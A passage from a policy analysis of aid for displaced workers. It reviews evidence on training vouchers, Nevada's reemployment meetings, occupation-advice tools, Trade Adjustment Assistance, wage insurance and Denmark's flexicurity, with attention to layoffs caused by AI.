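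Mathematica suggests multiplying by about three instead, which is close to dividing by 0.31, the share who used the program's money. That turns the $149 into roughly $450 a quarter. This estimates what public funding was worth to the people who used it, many of whom would have trained anyway, whereas dividing by 0.09 estimates what training was worth to people who would otherwise have gone without it. Dividing by 0.09 is less reliable because the offer also affected people who would have trained anyway. For example, trainees in the training-offer group started sooner, and more of them chose truck driving.

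### Whether 30 months was long enough

The typical trainee who finished a course started near the end of the third month and completed it in the eighth. The survey therefore covers almost two years after the course, and employer records cover slightly longer. Mathematica doubts that gains appeared later, because most earlier studies that found gains for similar people found them within three years.

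Mathematica calculated that the training offer would pay for itself if it raised earnings by more than $52 a quarter from the end of the survey period until the average participant turned 67. In the last four quarters of the employer records, the estimated gain was between $105 and $199 a quarter. If that gain was real and lasted, the training was worthwhile, but the trial was not designed to detect such small effects.

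Following people for longer might not have helped much. The limits ended after 15 months, and the adviser group could then apply for vouchers too. In the eighth quarter, 29% of its trainees were in class, compared with 23% of trainees in the training-offer group. If training works, these later trainees would also have started to earn more, narrowing the earnings gap between the groups.

### Did training fail, or did the test?

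The first report, *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (McConnell, Fortson and colleagues, 2016), covered 15 months and found that advisers raised earnings by about $600 a quarter, with little sign of a gain from training. Before the 30-month results came out, the Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank, described that report and argued, under the heading "History of Failure", that taxpayers already had little reason to expect much from the Labor Department's programs. It cited a trial of the Job Training Partnership Act at 16 sites in the late 1980s.

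The longer-term results supported the sceptics. The trial represented nearly the whole country, and neither source shows that the training offer raised total earnings. Only 41% of people in the training-offer group who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it. The sceptics can also use the main objection to the trial to support their own case. If four in ten people will train without the program's money, a legislature that provides it is paying for a lot of training that would have happened anyway.

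Defenders of training argue that the trial tested it too weakly and too early. Discussing the short-term results, Abt Associates argued that training may do the most for disadvantaged workers in the long run. The trial also took place when money was short and jobs were scarce, and it tested ordinary courses rather than training designed with employers. Mathematica's summary for policymakers, *What Works to Help Job Seekers*, is closer to the sceptics' view. It describes the evidence on training as inconclusive but suggests that the training was not effective.

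The vouchers that job centers were offering in 2012 led to little additional training and produced no measurable gain within three years, so scepticism about them is justified. But the trial doesn't show that training itself is ineffective, because it can't rule out a gain of several thousand dollars a year for someone who would otherwise have had no training.

Tax records are a third source of earnings data. They don't depend on memory, and they include self-employment income, which the employer records miss. Mastri and Rotz (2018) presented estimates based on tax records, *Adult and Dislocated Worker Program Impact Estimates with IRS Data*, at a conference in November 2018. The summary of the conference session, APPAM's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018), describes a plan to reconcile these estimates with the other sources but gives no figures. Better earnings data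 could show whether the survey exaggerated the benefit of advisers. They could help less with the dispute over training, because the share of people who trained would still differ by only nine percentage points between the groups.

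## Job search assistance in Nevada, and advice to look in other occupations

The WIA trial did not show which part of the advisers' work raised earnings. Nevada had run a simpler test in 2009. Its benefits agency picked new claimants at random and called them to a single meeting of about an hour to check their eligibility and give them personal help finding a job. They spent 4.4 fewer weeks on benefits than other claimants and earned 18% more over the next year and a half, although unemployment in the state averaged over 12%. Similar meetings in other states have had much smaller effects.

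### One hour in Las Vegas or Reno

Michaelides and Mueser (2017), in *Are Reemployment Services Effective?*, studied 31,793 people who started collecting unemployment benefits in Nevada's two big metropolitan areas in the second half of 2009. The state called 4,673 of them to a meeting, and the rest served as a comparison group. The state had already excluded people who were on temporary layoff, got work through a union hiring hall or were in training.

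Claimants called to a meeting received a letter around the time of their first benefit payment. It gave the date of the meeting, usually in the second to fourth week of the claim, and warned that they would lose benefits if they didn't come. At the meeting, staff went over their work history and asked what they were doing to find a job. If claimants passed this review, staff moved straight on to their skills, resume and a plan for their search, and could refer them directly to employers with suitable openings. Claimants didn't have to attend any further meetings.

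About 80% of the people in the meeting group turned up. About 68% of the group got this kind of personal help, compared with 10% of the comparison group, a difference of about 58 percentage points. The difference in the WIA trial was only 14 points.

The meeting group collected $1,145 less in benefits per person, and the program cost about $201 per participant, so the public saved roughly $940 on each. The cost figure excludes services that participants used later. More than half of the 4.4 weeks saved came from emergency benefits that Congress had added because of the recession, which brought the maximum to 99 weeks for most of these claimants. Without those benefits, the saving would have been 1.9 weeks. Most earlier American trials had saved about a week at best.

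People in the meeting group were also more likely to have a job, by 8.2 percentage points in the second quarter after the claim. The gap then narrowed but remained after six quarters, by which time they had earned $2,607 more on average.

Dividing $2,607 by the 59-percentage-point difference in personal help gives about $4,400 over eighteen months for each extra person helped. This is easier to believe than the WIA trial's $23,500 over three years, but it is still too high if some people went back to work just to avoid the meeting.

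### Was it the help or the check?

Michaelides and Mueser tried to answer this by looking at when people left benefits. Hardly anyone had met an adviser in the first few weeks, so an early gap between the groups would mostly reflect the threat effect and disqualifications. Most people had finished the program by week six, so a gap that opened later would be more likely to come from the help.

By the end of week five, 15.6% of the meeting group had left benefits, compared with 9.8% of the comparison group. The state disqualified under 2% of the meeting group, so most of the additional people who left did so by choice. Among people still on benefits after week five, 29.6% of the meeting group left over the next ten weeks, compared with 24.1% of the comparison group.

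By week fifteen the gap was 9.1 percentage points. If the two groups had left at the same rate after week five, it would have been about 4.4 points. So roughly half of the effect came in the first five weeks, when people were reacting to the letter, and the rest came later.

Something other than help could still explain the later half of the effect. Perhaps the people who left early would otherwise have stayed on benefits for months, and those who remained in the meeting group were the kind who find work quickly anyway. Michaelides and Mueser calculated that even in the most extreme case, this difference would explain less than a third of the later effect in any week up to week 13. They could not rule out that an hour with an adviser made people feel watched, so that they searched harder but not more effectively.

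Job search checks that come with little help seem to get people off benefits without getting more of them into work. Maryland tried three versions in 1994: a warning that officials might verify job applications, a requirement to contact four employers a week instead of two, and a workshop that most people skipped. Time on benefits fell by 0.6 to 0.9 weeks, with the whole drop coming in the first two weeks of the claim, and employment and earnings didn't change. In Kentucky, where fewer than half of the people referred to services got any, about three-quarters of the effect also came in the first two weeks.

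*The Labor Market Effects of US Reemployment Policy* (Michaelides and Mueser, 2020) compares four programs from the Great Recession. A program that referred people to services had the smallest effect, and only because some people left benefits to avoid it. Two programs that reviewed eligibility had larger effects, partly because more people left benefits to avoid the reviews. A legislature that counts only the weeks of benefits saved will have trouble distinguishing programs like these from one that helps people find jobs.

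### Why other states got less

From 2015, Jacob Klerman and colleagues at Abt ran a trial of similar programs in Indiana, New York, Washington and Wisconsin, with nearly 300,000 claimants. They found that the programs reduced time on unemployment benefits by an average of 1.3 weeks and raised first-year earnings by 2%. Straight Talk on Evidence (2020) reports that the second-year earnings gain was only 0.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

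The recession may explain the difference. When jobs are scarce, a person who doesn't find work early might be unemployed for a year, so helping her early is worth more. But Nevada repeated its trial with 91,151 claimants in 2014 and 2015, when the labor market was much healthier, and the gains were again large. The meeting group earned an average of $115,034 over five years, 13% more than the comparison group's $101,800, according to *A Replication Randomized Controlled Trial of the Nevada Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment* by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the trial.

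The second result is hard to explain by faster job finding alone. Benefits fell by $457 per person, less than two weeks' payments at the average rate in the first trial. Two weeks of work at these people's previous pay would have paid about $1,200, but the gain was $13,234. If the figure is right, the meeting must have led some people to better or longer-lasting jobs, or kept some from dropping out of work altogether.

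A more likely reason for the gap between states is that Nevada required both the check and the help and provided them in the same meeting. Some other states required only the check and typically sent people to a different office for help, which they often didn't receive. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Impact of the Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment (REA) Initiative* also considered this the probable explanation. But neither Nevada trial tested this explanation, because neither had a group that got the check without the help. Social Programs That Work's *Nevada’s Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment Program* (2023) notes that both trials took place in one state and calls for another elsewhere.

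### What RESEA took from Nevada

The federal government acted on the Nevada results before anyone had replicated them in another state. In 2015 the Labor Department told states to combine the eligibility review with mandatory counseling, and the program became RESEA. All fifty states have since changed their programs to include counseling.

Congress also required states, from 2023, to spend at least 25% of their RESEA grants on approaches that good studies had shown to improve employment and earnings. The share rises to 50% by 2027. Straight Talk on Evidence, whose publisher funded the second Nevada trial, objects that the Labor Department accepts any statistically significant effect, however small. In a trial with hundreds of thousands of people, a 1% rise in earnings can meet that standard. The rule then gives a state with such a program no more reason to change it than a state whose program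 raises earnings by 15%.

Several states have run their own trials. In *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment*, Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum followed 23,549 claimants in 2022 and 2023 and estimated that selection for the program raised wages by $1,153 a year. In *Experimental Evaluation of Missouri's Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment (RESEA) Program*, Mueser, Michaelides and colleagues (2025) found that the program reduced time on benefits and raised employment and earnings over three quarters.

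Two other states required more than one meeting. Michaelides, Mueser and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of the Wisconsin Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment (RESEA) Program* that a compulsory second session in Wisconsin cut time on benefits further. Iowa required regular meetings throughout each claim, and Michaelides, Mueser and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation of the Iowa RCM/RESEA Program* that the program as a whole produced substantial savings. Given the Maryland results, savings on benefits are weak evidence that the meetings helped people find work.

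All four trials took place when employers were hiring freely. The same small group of economists worked on the Nevada, Missouri, Wisconsin and Iowa evaluations, so the Rhode Island result is a useful separate check. It suggests that the gain is real but modest, and a state planning its budget would be wise to expect a gain closer to Rhode Island's than to Nevada's.

### Eight years later

Manoli, Michaelides and Patel (2018), in *Long-Term and Heterogeneous Effects of Job-Search Assistance*, linked the 2009 claimants to federal tax records up to 2017. The share with a wage or salary job was 4.2 percentage points higher in the meeting group in 2010 and 2.8 points higher in 2014, after which the difference faded. The meeting group's earnings stayed higher throughout, by a total of $18,879 over eight years. The paper describes this as an 83% increase, which must be a mistake. The comparison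 group earned an average of $15,055 in 2010 alone, and at that rate $18,879 would be about 16% of eight years' earnings.

These figures are less reliable than the eighteen-month ones because they depend on statistical adjustments as well as on the lottery. In the tax records, the two groups differed somewhat before the program, for example in age. The economists corrected for this by giving some people more weight than others and dropping those with no counterpart in the other group, who made up 26% of the meeting group and 48% of the comparison group.

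Some people may have ended up worse off. Manoli and colleagues used machine learning to predict how much the assistance helped each person, based on traits such as age, industry, location and earlier pay. For 30% to 40% of people, the predicted effect on employment in 2017 was negative. People with low employment rates gained most, while those with high rates tended to lose. Some of the predicted losses may be noise, since the average effect on employment that year was only about one percentage point. But the people with predicted losses were also more likely to move onto disability benefits.

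Manoli and colleagues suggest a reason. Advisers who want to get people off benefits quickly may encourage them to consider a wider range of jobs. This helps someone from a declining industry, who may not know where else her skills are useful, but someone whose skills are in demand would do better to hold out for a job like her last one. They didn't test this explanation, but other economists have tested the effects of suggesting new occupations to job seekers.

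### Suggesting another occupation

An adviser can know only so many occupations well, but software can use the job changes of thousands of earlier workers. Suppose that of 1,000 claims clerks who changed occupation, 150 went into customer service and 90 into billing, while 10% of all job changers go into customer service and 1% into billing. Claims clerks are then 1.5 times as likely as job changers in general to move into customer service and nine times as likely to move into billing. This suggests that billing uses more of what they know, even though more of them went into customer service.

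All of this describes the past, so if many clerks used to become payroll clerks, the software will keep suggesting payroll jobs until someone adds data on where jobs are disappearing.

Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, tested a job search page in Edinburgh that suggested other occupations. They invited unemployed people to a computer room every week for three months to search for real vacancies. Half of them got this page, which based its suggestions partly on how earlier workers had moved between occupations and partly on overlapping skills. These people looked at a wider range of jobs and got more interviews. The benefit was largest for people who had been searching narrowly and had been out of work for a few months. The experiment was too small to show whether the suggestions helped more people find jobs.

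The same economists then added occupation suggestions to a job search website for long-term unemployed people in Britain, an experiment they describe in *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice during Online Job Search?* (2022). More people found jobs in the suggested occupations. The effects on finding stable work were positive, but statistically significant only among people who had searched on the site at least once. Most people who never use such a site would at least attend a compulsory meeting.

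Van der Klaauw and Vethaak (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Broader Job Search Requirements for Unemployed Workers*, studied Dutch benefit recipients whose caseworkers could require them to apply outside their usual line of work. The requirement made them less likely to find a job. This fits the explanation Manoli and colleagues offered for Nevada, since having to search more widely also takes time away from applications that might have succeeded. A suggestion, unlike a requirement, leaves the choice to the job seeker, who may know more than the caseworker about her chances in her old field.

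### When everyone gets the same list

In the largest test, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues gave unemployed people in Denmark an online page with information about vacancies and suggested occupations (*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, 2022). They gave it to a larger share of job seekers in some regions than in others, to see whether the advice still worked when many people followed it.

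Advice to look in other occupations raised job seekers' hours and earnings over the following year where only a minority of them got it. Where most of them got it, much of the benefit disappeared because they were applying for the same vacancies. This is a form of crowding out among the people who got the advice.

Suppose a county has twelve openings for billing clerks and software suggests billing to five former claims clerks. All five might be hired. If an insurer closes its claims department and the software gives the same suggestion to 200 people, at least 188 of them will have to look elsewhere, after spending time on applications that had little chance. A better tool would track how many people had already seen each suggestion and spread them over several occupations. Some would then get their second-best or third-best match, so the average gain would probably still be smaller than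 when few people get advice.

### Cover letters written by AI

Many job seekers now use AI to help with their applications. The evidence that this helps them comes mainly from websites where businesses hire freelancers. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) randomly selected new users of one such site and offered them software that corrected their writing. Users offered the software were more likely to find work, and employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. Clearer writing apparently made it easier for employers to see what an applicant could do.

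That software corrected text people had written themselves, but a tool that writes the whole letter can make a careless applicant look careful. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied a freelancing site that introduced an AI cover letter writer. People with access to it sent letters that matched the job description more closely, and more employers replied to them. But a closely matched letter soon became a weaker predictor of a reply, and employers seemed to rely more on applicants' reviews from past jobs.

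*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines how employers lose information when applicants use AI to write cover letters. Before AI, a letter tailored to the job helped employers judge who would do the work well, because writing one took effort. These letters became much less useful once anyone could produce one in seconds. In the paper's simulation of a market where letters carry no information, employers hire the most able applicants less often and the least able more often.

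Hospitals don't hire billing clerks the way businesses hire freelancers, so the size of these effects may not carry over, but their direction is still a concern for displaced workers. Someone who has spent fifteen years with one insurer has no online reviews, and if she is changing occupation, she has no experience in the new one either. A thoughtful letter used to be one of the few ways she could explain why her old work had prepared her for the job. If employers stop reading letters, a referral from an adviser they trust could help her more than referrals helped the claimants in Nevada, where only 21% of the meeting group got one.

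## Trade Adjustment Assistance and wage insurance in the United States

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal program for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, cost about $27,000 a person, compared with about $200 for Nevada's compulsory meeting. It could pay for up to three years of training and support people while they studied, and it later added wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over. Congress has let the program lapse, but several proposals for workers displaced by AI use it as a model. These would also require proving why a group of people had lost their jobs, which was the hardest step in TAA.

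### How a group of workers qualified

Applying for Trade Adjustment Assistance began with a petition to the Labor Department. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reports that groups of three or more workers filed 38% of petitions, employers 36%, and unions and state job centers 13% each. Petitioners had to file within a year of the layoff. A supervisor in Washington then assigned the case to an investigator, who could demand confidential records from the company.

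The investigator looked for evidence that the plant had lost sales to imports, that its owner had moved production abroad, or that it supplied or bought from a firm in either position. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023), the legal test was whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the job losses. It didn't have to be the only cause. A ruling typically took up to 60 days. An approval covered everyone who lost a job at that plant from as much as a year before the petition until two years after the ruling, even if they didn't know about the petition.

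Approved workers went to their state's job center, where staff suggested courses but let them choose. After their unemployment benefits ran out, workers in training could collect a weekly payment of the same amount. The two together could last 130 weeks, compared with 26 weeks of ordinary benefits in most states. The median recipient got $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 a year in extended benefits. TAA also helped with job search, paid 90% of the cost of looking for work elsewhere or moving for a job, and offered a tax credit for health insurance.

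In 2021, 95% of participants received employment services and case management and 51% received training, but fewer than 1% received an allowance to look for work far from home or to move.

In 2018, an insurance worker whose employer moved her claims processing to an office abroad could have qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which covered service workers at the time. If the employer had replaced her with software instead, she would not have been eligible, even though her skills, town and lost salary would have been the same.

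### Who got in, and who is still waiting

Trade Adjustment Assistance missed most of the people it was meant for. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) recounts that officials approved none of the 26 petitions filed in the program's first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and in 1980 the government approved nearly 700,000 workers. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years.

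Chinese imports may have eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Hyman cites an estimate that only 25% to 45% of workers offered TAA took it up. The 60-day rulings were only part of the wait, and Leibenluft reports that workers often went months or years between losing their jobs and getting any services.

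Trade Adjustment Assistance spent a lot on each worker but stayed small because few workers took part. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) puts the program's spending from 2009 to 2022 at $9.2 billion for 341,311 workers, or about $27,000 each. Annual spending stayed under $1 billion even after the 2008 recession, when around 200,000 people a year received services.

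On July 1, 2022, the U.S. Department of Labor lost its authority to approve new groups of workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance because Congress had not renewed the program. People already in it can finish, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress still funds their benefits. Other workers have kept applying, and the department's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) reports that 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were awaiting investigation in March 2025. The department closed its online filing system that May and now takes petitions by fax or email, although it cannot approve them.

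Congress provided $50.3 million for 2026, and the U.S. Department of Labor has requested $28.8 million for 2027. The *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), which Representative Linda Sánchez introduced in the U.S. House in March, would revive and widen the program and let a single worker file a petition.

### Two evaluations that disagree

In 2012 Mathematica published an evaluation of TAA for the Labor Department. It compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits but not joined the program. Participants fell behind in employment and earnings while they trained. According to Leibenluft's summary, they had almost closed the gap after four years and were slightly ahead on some measures, but they had not made up for the time out of work. Mathematica estimated the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant, not counting any benefit from making free-trade measures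 easier to pass.

Hyman came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Using wage records for about 300,000 displaced workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia, Hyman estimated that TAA raised a worker's earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, even though workers gave up about $10,000 in income while training. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more.

Hyman's method compares workers whose petitions went to strict and lenient investigators, as in the earlier example. The Labor Department assigned cases mainly according to who had time, but also considered investigators' experience with a company or industry. Hyman adjusted for industry and experience, then scored each investigator by the share of their other cases they had approved. A petition was about 6 percentage points more likely to succeed if its investigator's score was 10 points higher. Any difference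 in later earnings between workers assigned to strict and lenient investigators should come from the extra approvals.

This comparison is fairer than Mathematica's, in which people who joined TAA may have had worse prospects than their matches in ways that weren't recorded. An investigator's leniency has nothing to do with a worker's prospects. Hyman checked this and found that lenient and strict investigators had received cases involving very similar workers.

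The two evaluations also covered different periods. Mathematica's participants lost their jobs just before the 2008 recession. Many were still training when it began, while the matched comparison workers had a chance to find work beforehand, and four years of data left little time for the benefits of a long course to appear. Hyman's records cover 1990 to 2011, so his ten-year results include only people with rulings by 2001. Those workers were displaced in the 1990s, when jobs were easier to find, which may explain some of the disagreement.

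Hyman's paper is inconsistent about who gained the $50,000. It describes the figure as an effect of approval, whether or not people enrolled. If only 25% to 45% enrolled and nobody else gained, each person who enrolled would have gained between $110,000 and $200,000. That is hard to believe, because workers in the data earned around $19,000 to $23,000 a year on average, so the gain would be about half of ten years' pay or more. In another passage, the paper attributes the $50,000 to people who took up the benefits, which is more plausible.

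The estimate also applies only to borderline cases. It is good evidence that TAA raised earnings, but weaker evidence of how much. Hyman estimated the program's annual rate of return at 0% to 9.1%, counting the costs of training, extended benefits and forgone pay. Hyman considers this a lower bound, partly because many approved workers never enrolled.

The WIA trial found no measurable gain from an offer of training, but its vouchers were worth far less than TAA's support and included no income support. TAA gave people enough to live on during a one- or two-year course, which may have led them to train for longer.

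### Why the gains faded

Approved workers at first earned more each year than rejected workers, but by the tenth year the two groups earned the same. Hyman found that the gain faded only in states where people trained for a short time, and concluded that short courses had taught skills that employers soon stopped wanting. About 62% of trainees took vocational courses, which were usually shorter than a community college degree.

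The occupations people trained for support this explanation. Between 2001 and 2007, the most common ones were computer operator, office clerk, transcribing-machine operator, medical assistant and nursing aide. The first three are office jobs much like Carol's, and software was already changing them.

But rejected workers may have caught up as they gained experience in new jobs or found training elsewhere. States with longer courses may also have had better colleges or more employers hiring. If so, making courses longer in other states would not necessarily make the gains last.

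A pay gain from retraining is still worth having if it fades, but its value depends heavily on how long it lasts. If a course raises a worker's pay by $10,000 in the first year and the gain shrinks steadily to nothing over ten years, the worker earns about $50,000 more in total. If AI made the skills obsolete sooner and the gain shrank to nothing over five years, the total would be about $25,000, which might not cover the cost of the course and the pay the worker gave up to take it.

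Hyman also found that the program increased moves and changes of industry most in places with high unemployment. In counties with above-median unemployment, approval made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labor market and 28 points more likely to change industry. Since so few people took the relocation money, the training probably made these moves possible.

Moving is a good response to a plant closure, because other towns may still be hiring. It would help Carol less if insurers everywhere bought the same software. She would also have to change occupation, and the new one would have to be safer from AI than the office jobs that many TAA trainees chose.

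### Wage insurance at 50

Older workers have fewer years in which to earn back the cost of a course. From 2009, people aged 50 or over whose group had won approval could skip training, take a lower-paid job and have the government make up part of the difference:

yearly payment = 0.5 × (old yearly pay − new yearly pay)

The wage insurance payments lasted up to two years and totaled at most $10,000. For most of the program's life, people whose new job paid over $50,000 a year got nothing.

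Suppose Carol is 52, used to earn $48,450 and qualifies for the program. If she took a hospital job paying $40,450, she would receive half the $8,000 gap each year, or $8,000 over two years. If the job paid only $30,450, half the gap would be $9,000 a year, but her payments would stop once they totaled $10,000.

The two years began when she found work or when her ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first. If those benefits lasted 26 weeks and she took a year to accept the $40,450 job, she would have only 18 months of payments left, worth $6,000. The insurance therefore encouraged people to go back to work sooner, because it made low-paid jobs worth more to them and they lost money if they waited too long.

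Hyman, Kovak and Leive followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms that had petitioned for TAA. To measure the effect of wage insurance, they looked for a sudden change in employment at age 50, the minimum age for the payments. People who lose their jobs at 49 and at 51 are much alike, but only the older ones could get the payments right away.

Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To separate this from the effect of wage insurance, the economists looked at workers whose petitions had failed, who had the same easier access to disability benefits but no wage insurance. Two years after the job loss, the employment rate rose by 8.8 percentage points at age 50 among approved workers and fell by 7.7 points among rejected ones. The difference of 16.5 points is the estimated effect of wage insurance.

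Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect had disappeared by the end of the fourth. Eligible workers found a job about three months sooner. Over four years they earned $18,260 more, excluding the insurance payments, than people just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. About two-thirds of the gain came from working more. The economists found no sign that people settled for worse jobs, or that the insurance helped them move into growing industries, which its supporters had hoped it would do.

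The true effects are probably smaller than the estimates. Nearly half of the 16.5 points comes from the drop among rejected workers, which is large for a change in disability rules. Only about 53% of eligible workers knew the insurance existed, so the average gain implies a gain of about $34,000 for each worker who knew, although payments averaged $5,600 among recipients. The economists' model of job search also predicted only about half of the measured reduction in time out of work.

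Lock-in among the younger workers, who could still get TAA's training, may also explain some of the early gap. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a study of 2,030 displaced workers in Virginia, found that most people under 50 took up training, while many older workers went straight back to work. After three years, the older group was no more likely than the younger one to have a job and was earning slightly less relative to its old pay. Four years may be too short to show which choice was better.

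Wage insurance was at least cheap. Hyman and colleagues estimate that for each eligible worker, the government spent about $2,970 on payments and $149 on administration, and got back $10,818 over four years in extra taxes and savings on unemployment benefits. Slightly over half of the $10,818 was savings on benefits, which TAA participants could draw for much longer than other workers. A program for other workers that saved nothing on benefits and raised earnings by only half as much would not pay for itself, but its net cost would be only a few hundred dollars per eligible worker.

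Wage insurance for everyone could have side effects that TAA was too small to cause. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for TAA's wage insurance. If millions were eligible, more of them would be competing for the same vacancies, and employers might offer lower wages, knowing that the government would make up half of the difference between a worker's old and new pay.

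### Could anyone certify that AI caused a layoff?

Leibenluft lists the White House Council of Economic Advisers, a Senate bill called the AI Workforce PREPARE Act and the AI company Anthropic among those who have pointed to TAA as a model. The simplest way to copy it would be to rewrite its three tests so that workers qualify if their employer replaced them with AI, lost customers to a competitor that used AI, or sold to or bought from a firm in either position.

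Carol would pass easily, since an investigator could check her insurer's contract for the claims software. But suppose a rival insurer with 40 clerks gives them an AI assistant, loses a tenth of its policyholders and cuts 15 of the clerks' jobs, all in one year. The lost business would account for about four of the cuts. The assistant could have caused the other 11, or the company may have had too many clerks for years. The policyholders may even have left because Carol's insurer used its savings from AI to cut prices.

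Under TAA's rule, the investigator would not have to decide which clerks had lost their jobs to AI. If AI had "contributed importantly", all 15 would qualify; otherwise none would. This makes the ruling simpler but leaves a lot to one person's judgment. Trade investigators could at least look for imports or a new factory abroad, but they still needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation, according to Hyman and colleagues. Hyman's study was possible only because the outcome depended partly on which investigator got the case.

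Investigators would also need employers to cooperate. In Hyman's data, petitions from employers were 22 percentage points more likely to succeed than comparable ones from state job centers. A company may credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway because it wants to look advanced, or call the same cuts a reorganization because it fears bad publicity. If a company stops replacing people who leave, there is no layoff to certify, even though there are fewer jobs for everyone else.

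A ruling on whether AI caused a layoff would probably take at least as long as one on whether trade did. If 15 clerks needed two months to learn about the program and file a petition, and the investigation took another 60 days, the clerks would have used about four of their six months of ordinary unemployment benefits before they could start a course. This estimate assumes no backlog, but a wave of AI layoffs would create one when workers most needed a quick ruling.

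### Helping people without asking why they lost their jobs

Leibenluft thinks TAA's administrators spent too much effort screening out ineligible workers. One alternative is automatic eligibility for anyone who loses a job in an occupation or industry on a high-risk list. Officials could draw up the list in advance, so Carol would qualify on the day she was laid off. Some clerks who lost their jobs for reasons other than AI would also qualify, but they would be looking for work in the same shrinking occupation. The harder problem is keeping the list up to date, because official projections change slowly and AI exposure doesn't show which jobs will disappear.

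Help could also start before the layoff. Employers already have to give 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs, and Leibenluft suggests attaching aid to these notices and giving firms incentives to warn workers earlier. Workers could then choose a training course while still employed. Official evaluations of TAA found that some people had to choose while still distressed about losing a job they had held for decades.

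Some employers and unions set up similar programs, called automation funds, in the 1960s. The fund at the meatpacking company Armour began badly but later combined retraining, relocation and government services. An employer with its own fund can help everyone it lays off without waiting for a federal ruling on the cause of the layoffs, but few office workers today have a union to negotiate such a fund.

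Leibenluft mainly recommends better support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those whom AI harms in particular ways. If only workers displaced by AI got better support, a well-paid analyst who lost her job to AI could get years of help, while a warehouse worker whose employer went bankrupt would get 26 weeks of benefits. Some extra help may still be justified because people from fast-changing occupations tend to lose more when they are laid off.

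Offering TAA's full benefits to all displaced workers would cost the government roughly $7 billion to $12 billion per million people who lost their jobs, if 25% to 45% of them took up the benefits at about $27,000 each. Wage insurance would cost about $3 billion per million eligible workers before any savings. That assumes younger people would use it as the over-50s did, which nobody has tested. Giving a million displaced workers a meeting like Nevada's would cost about $200 million.

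Limiting aid to job losses with a particular cause reduces spending mainly by turning people away. Between 1974 and 2016, workers and their representatives filed TAA petitions covering about 8.2 million people. The Labor Department rejected about 37% of them, leaving roughly 3 million people without the program's help, many of whom had also lost their jobs.

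## Denmark's flexicurity

A Danish clerk who loses her job to software can get the same help as one whose employer moved the work abroad, because nobody has to certify why the job disappeared. Under Denmark's system, called flexicurity, employers can dismiss people easily, and unemployed people get generous benefits. They keep those benefits only if they meet a caseworker regularly and join programs when told to. Danes lose less income after a layoff than workers in most of the other European countries that economists have compared. The meetings and courses probably explain only part of that difference.

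### How the three parts depend on each other

*What Works for the Unemployed?* (Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen, 2025) describes unemployment benefits that replace 90% of earlier pay for up to two years, with a maximum of $3,075 a month. Carol, who earned about $4,040 a month as a claims clerk, would reach the maximum and get 76% of her old pay. An engineer who earned $8,000 a month would get 38%. To qualify, workers must pay into a government-subsidized unemployment insurance fund. About 80% of the workforce belongs to one, and the rest can get only means-tested assistance.

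Benefits this high make a layoff easier to bear, so workers have less reason to fight for strict rules against dismissal. But the benefits also weaken the incentive to go back to work. A cleaner who earned $3,000 a month would get $2,700 in benefits, so returning to the same pay would raise her income by only $300 a month before tax. The compulsory meetings and programs are meant to offset this weaker incentive.

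People usually first meet a caseworker in their fifth week of unemployment. Meetings last 30 to 45 minutes, and people have four on average before they leave unemployment. Among those who met a caseworker between 2012 and 2018, caseworkers assigned 39% to a classroom course within a year and 25% to an internship or a subsidized job. Some got both, and 48% got neither. A caseworker can stop the benefits of anyone who refuses an assignment. All the evidence below predates the employment reform that Danish politicians agreed on in 2025.

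Denmark spends up to 2% of GDP on active labor market programs, among the highest shares in the world, according to Humlum and colleagues. Two percent of American GDP is about $600 billion a year, hundreds of times what Trade Adjustment Assistance cost.

Denmark's history suggests that making the programs compulsory matters. Rosholm (2008) points out in *Experimental Evidence on the Nature of the Danish Employment Miracle* that Denmark already had easy dismissal and generous benefits in the 1980s, when unemployment stayed high. A 1994 reform began to make the programs more demanding. Until 2003, people who had been unemployed for a year had to spend at least 80% of any further time out of work in programs, and critics complained of a "programme factory". By 2005 unemployment had fallen to 4.8%, compared with 8.7% in the OECD's European members. But one country's history isn't enough to separate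 the effect of a reform from that of a strong economy, and most studies of Danish programs had found that they did little for participants.

### Born before the 16th

In the winter of 2005–06, two Danish counties tested a much stricter regime on newly unemployed people. Those born on the 1st to the 15th of a month got the new treatment, and those born later in the month got the usual services. The day of the month on which someone is born has nothing to do with how quickly they find work, so the assignment was effectively random.

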